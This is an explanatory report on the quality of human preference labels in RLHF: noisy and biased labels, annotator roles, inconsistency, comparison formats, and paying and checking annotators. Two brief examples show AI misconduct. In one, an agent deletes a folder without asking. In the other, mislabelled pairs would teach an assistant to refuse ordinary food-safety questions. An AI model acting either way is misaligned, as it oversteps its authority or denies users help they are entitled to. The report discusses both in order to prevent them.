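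Without such a judge, developers can check labels against the combined scores of several reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For each pair, they averaged the models' score gaps, meaning the score of the response labeled better minus the score of the other. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels with the highest averages but only 16% of those with the lowest. A reward model trained on the fifth of the data with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, but reversing those labels made the data useful for training.

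Voting works when errors are scattered, because the models learn from the correct majority of labels and can then recognize the exceptions. It cannot detect a bias that most annotators share. If most annotators favour long answers, all ten models learn to favour them too, and their vote may wrongly reverse the labels of the few annotators who chose a better short answer.

Other repairs change the training rule but not the labels. Label smoothing treats each label as probably right, say with 90% confidence, so that training pushes the model less strongly to fit every mistake. Noise-corrected losses use an assumed error rate to calculate what the model's predicted preferences would look like after that many flips, then compare the result with the recorded labels. In the rice example, the correction turns the observed 68% back into the true 80%. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested both approaches,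 and the table shows the win rates, averaged over the same two models and two tasks as before.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best of 20 | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| with label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| with noise correction | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| with label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
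| with noise correction | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Label smoothing made little difference. With noise correction, a reward model trained with an additional 20% of labels flipped was as good as an ordinary one trained without the added flips. Noise correction improved DPO even more, but probably not only by handling wrong labels. IPO, a variant of DPO that does not estimate an error rate, also beat ordinary DPO by wide margins, so ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline in these tests.

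The correction assumes that one answer in each pair is better and that everyone would choose it if they made no mistakes. If people really do split 80–20 and every label is correct, a developer who assumes a 20% error rate will "recover" a unanimous preference and erase the minority's view. The correction also doesn't undo the length habit. It changes the observed 48% to 47%, slightly further in the wrong direction.

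Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate error rate for each pair from features of the answers. On the data where the win rate of ordinary DPO had fallen to 34%, their method kept it at 89%. The method used only length, which was one of several features that had influenced the flips, so it worked without a complete account of the errors. With human labels, however, developers have to guess which features matter. The mathematical guarantee that the method will find the right error rates also assumes that the model's judgments of quality are already accurate.

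*CleanRM* (October 2026) proposes using a few clean labels to guide training on many unreliable ones. This is the most promising idea for systematic errors, because the trusted labels supply information that the flawed ones lack. It still requires paying for careful judgments, though perhaps not very many.

### What an accuracy target should specify

A target such as "90% accurate" means little until developers say whose judgment counts as correct. Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators about 63% of the time, and Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels are wrong. That estimate looks too low, because about 37% would be wrong if the researchers were always right, and about 25% if both groups made independent mistakes equally often. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 39%. Some of these "errors"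 are probably honest differences of opinion, which developers should count separately when they set a target.

The target should also set limits for particular kinds of comparison. In the worked example, the random errors and the length habit each leave 80% of the labels unchanged overall. The random errors do so in every kind of pair, but the length habit leaves 92% unchanged when the better answer is longer and only 68% when it is shorter. Developers can check for similar gaps by length, tone, subject and anything else they suspect annotators reward. Close calls also need a separate accuracy figure, because any group of annotators would look good on easy test pairs. Graded labels help identify the close calls. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on ratings from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and the models predicted the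 rating to within one level about 85% of the time.

The limits determine how many trusted judgments the check requires. If annotators are right about 85% of the time, a test of 400 comparisons measures their overall accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points. Measuring the difference in accuracy between short-answer and long-answer pairs to within 5 points takes about 400 of each.

When errors are random, the right target for the error rate depends partly on price. Reducing the rate from 20% to 10% makes each label on a close pair worth about 1.8 of the old ones. Having three people judge every pair and taking the majority achieves almost that reduction, but it costs three times as much, so labelling more pairs once each is usually a better use of the money. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' decision to have most of their comparisons judged only once. The calculation does not apply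 to errors that annotators share.

Developers can also test how much label accuracy their own project needs by flipping another 10% of their labels at random, retraining, and asking trusted judges to compare the new policy with the original. If the judges see hardly any difference, paying to remove random errors will probably help little. Developers can repeat the test with flips that favour long answers to see how much harm a bias shared by labellers could do.

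## Writing the instructions and designing the comparison

Once developers have decided whose judgment counts as correct, they have to tell their annotators. An annotator asked to choose "the less offensive answer" could apply the company's policy, guess what most people would think, or give her own opinion. These approaches can produce different labels for the same pair of answers, and the dataset won't show which one she used.

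### Whose judgment a label expresses

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators judge as the developers would if the developers had the time. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used annotators this way. In the second, evidence, annotators supply something the developers do not know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the third, authority, annotators settle the question themselves. For example, a developer could ask a representative group of citizens whether a model should take a position on a disputed election, and commit to following their decision.

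Evidence and authority differ most when the developers disagree with a label. If a pharmacist corrects them, they should listen because she probably knows better, but they could still overrule her if they had stronger evidence. A group with authority has its decision count because its members represent the public and the developers agreed to accept it, whether or not the group knows better. Coyne thinks it implausible that a single annotator could have this authority.

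The roles call for different questions, different people and different ways of handling disagreement. The questions in the table are Coyne's examples.

| Role | Question | Whom to ask | When annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People who judge as the developers do | The developers decide, then clarify the instructions |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with expertise | Look for the correct answer; a majority vote may help |
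| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative group | Apply a fair decision rule, usually majority vote |

A low agreement rate is a bad sign under extension, or when annotators give evidence about facts, because they are all aiming at the same answer. It may be the right result when annotators report what a divided community thinks. In that case, developers who dismiss annotators for disagreeing with the majority lose information they paid for.

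Projects often mix the roles unintentionally. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm or their own. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement in published datasets, though he has not tested this. He recommends collecting labels for each quality separately, using the role that suits it: extension for tone, evidence for doses and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies.

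Even when annotators label each quality separately, somebody has to decide how much each one counts towards the final score, because the politer answer may be the less accurate one. For most commercial models, extension seems the honest default for that decision, because the developers will choose the weights whatever they call the process. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to its annotators while keeping control itself.

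### Anthropic's loose instructions

In 2022, the year of InstructGPT's detailed guidelines, Anthropic gave annotators little guidance when it collected HH-RLHF, the dataset behind several of the label-flipping experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test training methods and did not try to define "helpful" or "harmless". They mostly let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

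They did keep helpfulness and harmlessness apart, as *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes. Annotators compared answers for helpfulness in one dataset, and for the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and then compared the results for harmlessness. The researchers chose annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as good for the money as a smaller one with more checking. Coyne reads this as the evidence role, although the researchers also mixed in some of their own judgment by discussing hard cases with annotators in a chat channel.

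Annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time. Some later papers misdescribe this figure, which does not measure how often annotators agreed with each other. If both groups chose each side equally often, 63% agreement is a kappa of 0.26. The equivalent kappa for OpenAI's 2020 project was about twice as high, but judging summaries of Reddit posts is a narrower task than judging open conversation.

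The low figure is partly a result of the instructions. The researchers had told people to use their own idea of helpfulness, so a judgment that differed from the researchers' own was not necessarily a mistake. Training still worked with the loose instructions. The resulting models did better on almost all the language tests that Bai and colleagues ran, and those trained on both datasets were much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues did not test a version with detailed guidelines, so nobody knows how much better the models would have been with them.

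The harm may fall more on people who reuse the data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counted more than 200 models trained on it. Their developers inherited a mixture of unwritten private standards.

For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their own annotators review some of these comparisons. Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. For example, one user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else the model would recommend. The original annotator chose an answer offering more board games over one suggesting dancing, hiking and cooking. But when the new annotators disagreed with each other, the main causes were different thresholds for the same quality (37%), different ideas of what mattered (29%) and questions that depended on personal taste (28%). The remaining 6% had other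 causes, including carelessness. Clearer instructions could address the first two causes, but answering questions of taste requires more information about the user.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Different standards explain why two people disagree, but the same person may also judge the same answer differently on two occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many labels do not express preferences at all. They sort responses into four types:

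- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click something.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, from whichever consideration comes to mind.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who misread the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, and should survive a delay or a change of wording.

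They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the process that produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

Their first test used PRISM, a dataset of scores from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They searched for similar prompts scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The 55% figure fits their other results better. The average difference over all pairs was 23.7 points, so if 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

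Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves, because the search matched only prompts, not answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same answer. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring a different answer, so a different score may have been right.

The best evidence comes from the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Their example of a constructed preference is a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the same person scored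 it 87 and 54.

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers treated generic content, such as a greeting, as a sign that no real preference was plausible, and then found that all 18 generic cases were non-attitudes. A bored annotator would also give inconsistent answers, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

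In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. PluriHarms compared each person's ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts and found differences of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. But the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other in four of the pairs, and about 106 of the 240 differences went in the expected direction by the definitions in their appendix. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better test of consistency, and ratings on these still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 5% for a pair about the education of bank executives.

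Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts, which is probably the finding people will quote most. The researchers measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. The appendix reports flipped verdicts only as counts, from simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts flipped when the less variable annotators judged alone, and 11 when the more variable ones did.

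So the verdict depends on which annotators are included, but filtering them may not improve it. Suppose Ann rates three prompts about weapons at 95 each, while Ben rates them at 20, 60 and 95 because one asks about museum pieces and another about hunting law. Ben's ratings vary more, but he may have read more closely. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the result of random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model.

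They also found that age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. So developers can't avoid inconsistency by hiring a certain kind of person, and have to look for it in the labels.

### Telling error from legitimate disagreement

If six of ten annotators prefer one answer and four prefer the other, the split alone doesn't show whether the minority made a mistake. Four questions can help find out.

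The first is whether the disagreement is about a fact that someone can check. If four people thought it was safe to leave cooked rice on the counter overnight, they were wrong.

If there is no such fact, developers can show people the same pair again later. People who switch their answers at random have no firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeated judgments add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to detect random clicking but not to rank careful people, since an 80% consistency rate measured on 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 points.

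Annotators who are each consistent may still interpret the criterion differently, so developers should also ask what each person took it to mean. For example, one annotator may think "helpful" means "informative" while another thinks it means "comforting". Repeated items cannot detect this difference, but developers can find it through short interviews or by requiring annotators to mark which quality decided their choice.

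Finally, the right answer may depend on something the prompt leaves out. If two annotators disagree about a travel recommendation, one may be imagining a family and the other a solo traveller. Writing a separate version of the prompt for each type of traveller can make both comparisons easy to judge.

If annotators still disagree after all four checks, the disagreement is probably legitimate, and more training would only hide it. When a community is split on whether something is offensive, that split is a finding, so developers should record the share of people who hold each view. When the disagreement is about tone, developers can settle it and add their decision to the guidelines.

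Averaging works when annotators are looking for the same answer and are right more often than not. If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Laypeople judging a drug dose may be wrong more often than not, because the wrong answer sounds more convincing, so their majority shouldn't outvote a pharmacist. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

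Averaging also goes wrong when people want different things. If half the annotators rate a refusal at 90 and the other half at 10, the mean is 50, the same as for a dull answer that everyone rates at 50. The Bradley–Terry model similarly gives two answers equal scores when annotators split evenly between them, even if each answer would serve half the users badly. Training on these scores doesn't reward the policy for finding out which kind of user it is talking to. If the groups are identifiable, developers can include the user's needs in the prompt or train separate reward models. Otherwise they have to choose which users to serve less well, a choice that averaging hides.

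### Choosing the comparison format

Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect the labels. The most important choice is whether to rank answers against each other or rate them one at a time.

Most projects train on rankings, mainly because people use rating scales differently. A generous annotator might rate answers A and B at 90 and 80, and a strict one at 60 and 50. Both prefer A, but pooling their ratings would put the generous annotator's B ahead of the strict annotator's A. Ratings do record whether an answer is good in absolute terms, which rankings can't. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs. UltraFeedback did this by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower one. But the two formats are not interchangeable, because people may choose A over B directly and still give B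 the higher rating, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

A ranking can also record how strongly someone prefers an answer. Anthropic's interface for HH-RLHF had eight levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers for training. Paying for many levels has little benefit, even for finding close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues treat differences of less than 15 points on a 100-point scale as ordinary noise, which leaves about seven meaningful levels.

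Eight levels have no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie. Developers can train on ties by giving each answer half a win:

loss = −½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that annotators prefer A. The loss is smallest when p is 0.5, so a tie trains the reward model to score the answers equally. If the interface forces a choice, people will pick A about half the time, and over many labels the result is the same. But most projects collect only one label for most pairs, and a single forced choice pushes apart two scores that should be equal. If ties are allowed, annotators may use them to avoid difficult comparisons, so the instructions should define a tie narrowly.

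When both answers are bad, developers need a separate button for "both unacceptable", and then a better answer to put in the comparison, because no choice between the two can teach the reward model that both deserve low scores. When Yeh and colleagues examined pairs in which their annotators considered both answers bad, 39% of the problems came from harmful suggestions in both and 36% from false or irrelevant content in both. HH-RLHF's annotators had no way to reject both, so they had to choose at random or on some trivial detail. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from two wrong answers if one is less wrong than the other, but the annotator has to be able to tell which.

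Annotators can also judge accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, which shows why they disagree. Coyne cites work by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which labels for separate aspects gave better results than overall labels. However, annotators have to make more decisions per pair, and developers still have to combine the separate judgments. A fixed order of priority, such as accuracy before clarity, is easier to apply consistently than numerical weights.

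The case for asking annotators to write down their reasons is weaker. Written reasons are useful in a pilot because they show which instructions annotators have misunderstood. But there is no good evidence that writing them makes labels more accurate, and Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that people will readily justify a choice they did not make. For routine work, annotators can just mark the criterion that decided their choice, which takes a second and gives developers most of what they need.

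Developers must decide which turns of a conversation annotators should judge, and they usually ask for a comparison of only the last answers. If annotators judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, and developers can turn one long exchange into many training examples. This requires care because the examples overlap and long conversations can dominate the data. Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since people may favour answers that agree with them. A separate judge avoids this but makes live conversations impractical, because someone has to choose an answer before the next turn can begin.

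### Teaching people the algorithm's rule

For longer tasks, developers must also decide whether annotators should judge results or decisions. Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder without asking, and it happens to be the right one. An annotator judging results may reward the agent, but one judging decisions may not. The training algorithm is based on an assumption about which rule annotators follow, and it will draw wrong inferences from their labels if they follow a different one.

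Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's choices closer to the assumed rule. Their participants compared short drives by a vehicle on a grid map. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Under the partial-return rule, the better drive is the one that collects more points on the stretch shown, while under the regret rule it is the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. A drive that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination could therefore be better under partial return but worse under regret.

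In a preliminary experiment with about 40 people per group, the interface displayed each drive's points or regret, and people's choices moved towards the rule based on the displayed measure. Real projects can't display these measures because calculating them requires already knowing the correct rewards. The researchers therefore taught groups of ten to apply one of the rules themselves. Both groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group. A reward function learned from the regret labels led to good driving more often than before, but one learned from the partial-return labels did worse, even though people had followed that rule more closely. The researchers attribute the worse result to the partial-return rule itself, since choices based on it may not contain enough information to identify the true rewards.

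The training transferred only partly to a second game with a different map and different rewards. People taught partial return still followed it there, but those taught regret were no closer to the regret rule than the untrained group. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and it also had less room to improve because untrained people's judgments were already close to the regret rule.

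The easiest method was to change the question. Each group of nine people saw one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small shift towards partial return. The question about decisions produced a shift small enough to be chance. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to promote a third rule, based on expected results, moved people significantly towards regret instead. Wording affects the labels, but not always as intended, so developers need to test each wording.

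These were small studies in a simple grid world, and the researchers had taught participants the correct rewards beforehand. The statistical tests also compare individual labels, so ten people count as several hundred observations even though one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules hardly differ for a single answer from a language model. Their results matter more for agents and long conversations, where an annotator should know whether to reward luck.

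### From "more helpful" to a usable instruction

Suppose that the developers of a cooking assistant begin with the instruction "Choose the more helpful answer". They want annotators to apply the company's standards, so the role is extension, except that questions about food safety have factual answers. A usable version might read:

> Choose the answer that would serve an ordinary home cook better. Apply these rules in order, even if your own taste differs.
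>
> 1. **Safety and accuracy:** An answer that could make someone ill loses to one that could not. Check any claim you are unsure of. If you still cannot tell, mark "needs an expert".
> 2. **What the cook needs:** Prefer the answer that gives the cook enough information to act.
> 3. **Clarity:** Prefer the answer that is easier to follow. Do not reward length, friendliness, or warnings that don't affect what the cook should do.
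>
> Mark "about equal" only if you have applied all three rules and would not mind which answer the cook received. Mark "both unacceptable" if you would not want the cook to receive either. Otherwise, choose one and mark the rule that decided it.

For the question about freezing rice, the friendly answer that recommends cooling it overnight loses under rule 1, regardless of its tone. If both answers recommend cooling the rice overnight, the annotator marks both unacceptable, and the developers generate new answers. The sentence about warnings is meant to prevent the kind of hedging that InstructGPT learned.

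An edge case shows what the rules leave out. A user writes, "I left cooked rice out all night. How do I reheat it?" One answer gives reheating instructions, and another tells her to throw the rice away because reheating may not destroy the toxins. The second answer wins under rule 1, although it doesn't do what she asked. But suppose the only alternative to the reheating instructions is "I can't help with that." The refusal can't make anyone ill, so it wins under rule 1, and enough labels like this would teach the model to refuse questions about food safety. The developers should add this case to the instructions and tell annotators to reject both answers, because a refusal that leaves the user in danger is also unacceptable.

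Before paying for thousands of labels, the developers can judge 50 varied pairs themselves and have several annotators do the same independently. When their choices differ, the rules they marked help locate the cause. If people disagree under rule 1, someone has a fact wrong or the pair needs an expert. If they disagree under rule 2, they are probably imagining cooks with different levels of experience, and the instructions should say whether the cook already knows how to boil rice.

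## Recruiting, paying and checking annotators

Even clear instructions fail if annotators lack the knowledge to apply them or don't make the effort. The rules for the cooking assistant require annotators to check any claim they are unsure of, but someone who has never heard that warm rice can be dangerous won't feel unsure. Developers have to decide how much knowledge to pay for and how to find out whether they are getting it.

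### Crowdworkers, contractors and experts

Crowdworkers do short jobs on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They can judge whether a recipe is easy to follow or a reply sounds rude, and a varied crowd is the natural choice when developers want to know what the public thinks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation assisted by language models, reports that Prolific recommends paying $12 an hour, 1.6 times the US minimum wage.

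Trained contractors stay with one project for weeks or months, as the 40 who worked on InstructGPT did. They can learn a long policy and its exceptions, and each produces enough labels for developers to assess their work.

Experts such as doctors and programmers can catch wrong answers that would convince other people, but they cost more. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay written after August 2025 by circe, who trains language models, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Outlier advertised $50 an hour for writing mathematics problems and correcting a model's solutions. But half the friend's tasks involved reviewing other people's problems for $25 an hour, so the friend would average $37.50 an hour if both kinds of work took equal time. Scale also advertised $80 an hour to people with doctorates.

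None of these projects gave the same comparisons to all three groups, so there is no direct measure of what the extra money buys.

### How Nvidia collected HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how Nvidia combined general annotators with specialists. Two companies recruited and managed the annotators.

| Subset | Comparisons | Vendor | Extra entry requirement |
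|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | A relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language |

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, which ran from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other and had no option for a tie. They wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. They could search the web to check facts, but the guidelines prohibited using language models.

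The researchers then dropped every pair in which at least one annotator had marked neither answer as valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Annotator agreement in the resulting dataset is 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

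The filtering alone would have raised the published kappa considerably. Even if five people click at random, at least three must favour the same answer, and those three cannot be more than two points apart, so the pair passes. The disagreement filter can therefore only remove pairs that three or four people judged. The kappa describes only the judgments that survived, so we can infer little from it about how often annotators agreed before filtering.

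The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale's annotators often rated one answer "better", while Translated's tended to choose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who hires two vendors can tell these explanations apart by having both label some of the same pairs.

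Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above the previous best. This is good evidence that the dataset is useful, but it doesn't show how much the specialists contributed, because no general annotators labelled the specialist pairs for comparison.

### When experts disagree

Experts hired to give feedback may still apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers from four language models to invented users with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists scored eight qualities on five-point scales, using a detailed rubric. They had spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences.

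Only 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They agreed least about boundaries, or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system. On this scale, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

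Interviews revealed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. C gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the model not claim to offer therapy and that it suggest professional help. Both standards are reasonable, and each psychiatrist applied theirs consistently.

Jafari and colleagues call this kind of disagreement irreducible, which seems too strong for this example. Whether a product should remind users that it is an AI is a policy question that its developers could settle by adding a line to the rubric. Other differences are harder to settle. Psychiatrist B, for instance, worried that a safe but cold answer would make a user in distress close the chat, whereas A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. A developer without clinical training has no good basis for choosing between these priorities.

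A strict scorer and a generous one can still prefer the same response, so the figures overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. But C's boundary scores hardly varied, so most pairs would tie on those scores.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide, where their scores lay 0.60 points from the group's average, than about answers on ADHD, where they lay 0.46 points from it. (Answers about hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than those about suicide or self-harm, although the abstract says those two topics produced the most.) It is harder to tell what the psychiatrists thought about harm, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but interprets C's high harm scores as a sign that C found the answers dangerous.

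Averaging scores from eight or nine psychiatrists per answer would, by the standard formula, raise reliability from 0.27 to about 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. But averaging would still hide conflicts like the one between A and C. Three people are too few to show how common such conflicts are, though psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which kappa for psychiatric diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78.

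### Paying for effort nobody can see

Annotators who know the right standard may still not apply it. If a project pays $1 per comparison, someone who spends five minutes reading both answers and checking the facts earns $12 an hour, while someone who clicks after 30 seconds earns $120. The buyer can't tell from the label which of them produced it. Even with hourly pay, the buyer can't see whether an annotator spent the hour reading.

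Hiring annotators creates a problem that economists call moral hazard. Careful work takes effort from the annotator but benefits the buyer, who cannot observe that effort directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the trained model is little help in finding careless annotators, because developers mix everyone's labels together before training. Developers therefore need to check each annotator individually.

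Gold questions, which have known answers, are one way to check annotators. A project might mix ten into an annotator's work and require at least eight correct answers. If each question has two options, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance rises to 38% for someone who is right 70% of the time and 93% for someone who is right 90% of the time.

A ten-question test with a pass mark of 80% screens out most guessers but passes more than a third of the people who are right only 70% of the time. The table shows results for longer tests with the same pass mark.

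| Gold questions (pass mark) | Chance of passing if guessing | If 70% accurate | If 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8) | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| 20 (16) | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |
| 40 (32) | under 0.01% | 11% | 98% |
| 100 (80) | practically zero | 2% | 99.9% |

A short test is therefore reasonable for screening applicants, but deciding whom to keep takes about 40 questions. Dismissing annotators for failing a short weekly test would also be unfair, because over ten weeks an annotator who is right 90% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once. It is better to add up several weeks' results before dismissing anyone.

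If one comparison in twenty is a gold question, an annotator has to judge 800 comparisons to answer 40 gold questions. Annotators made only about 19 to 32 judgments each, on average, on the pairs in HelpSteer3, so at one in twenty a typical annotator would have seen one or two gold questions. This is a practical reason to use a smaller group of annotators who stay longer.

### Tying pay to the checks

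A buyer can also pay a bonus to annotators who pass. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time when she works carefully and 70% when she skims. Careful work takes her two more hours per batch, and she values her time at $15 an hour. With ten gold questions in the batch, careful work raises her chance of passing by 55 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $55 to make the extra $30 of effort worthwhile. With 40 gold questions, it raises her chance by 87 points, and a bonus of about $34 is enough.

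However, a bonus gives the annotator no reason to do better than the pass mark requires. As the test becomes more precise, she can reduce her effort until she is just good enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with linear pay, which rises steadily with the score, by calculating how much worse off the buyer is under each scheme than if it could see the annotator's effort. When the number of checked items is already large, quadrupling it cuts that loss to about a quarter with linear pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. These theoretical results assume that annotators weigh pay against effort consistently, and the researchers did not test them on working annotators.

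Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, in which they argue that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. Two competent histories of the bed make a poor gold question, because a careful annotator could choose either. To find clear cases, they selected the pairs where a reward model was most certain of its choice. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choices for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

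They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks were gold questions. The others saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both checks right received a bonus of half that amount.

| Accuracy on the other seven comparisons | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
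|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with the answer in the text | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real gold questions separated good annotators from weaker ones slightly better, as expected, since a person can obey an obvious instruction without reading the answers. But one comparison in seven equals 14 points, so even the larger difference is less than one comparison per person. With 45 people in each group, the four-point advantage of real gold questions could easily be chance. Someone guessing would also have earned the bonus a quarter of the time.

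The experiment cannot show whether bonuses improve work, because both groups could earn one. It also cannot show whether passing predicts good judgment on close comparisons, because the seven ordinary ones had fairly clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, which fits the arithmetic above.

If a reward model picks the gold questions, people should review them. A reward model that favours long answers will be most certain about pairs in which the longer answer wins, so annotators who share that bias will score better on the check.

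### Repeated items and second opinions

A developer who has no answer key can have an expert judge a sample of each annotator's pairs. This works poorly when preferences are divided. Suppose careful people and experts both split 80–20 on a set of pairs. A careful annotator will agree with the expert 68% of the time, and an annotator who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will agree 64% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 1,900 expert checks, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of failing the careful annotator and a 5% risk of passing the careless one. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator. They point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling.

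Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some pairs instead. Their model predicts that if careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs will do so 86% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 110 repeats, far more than the 15 to 20 they recommend.

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will still get a perfect score on this check, so it works best alongside gold questions, especially ones where the shorter answer is right.

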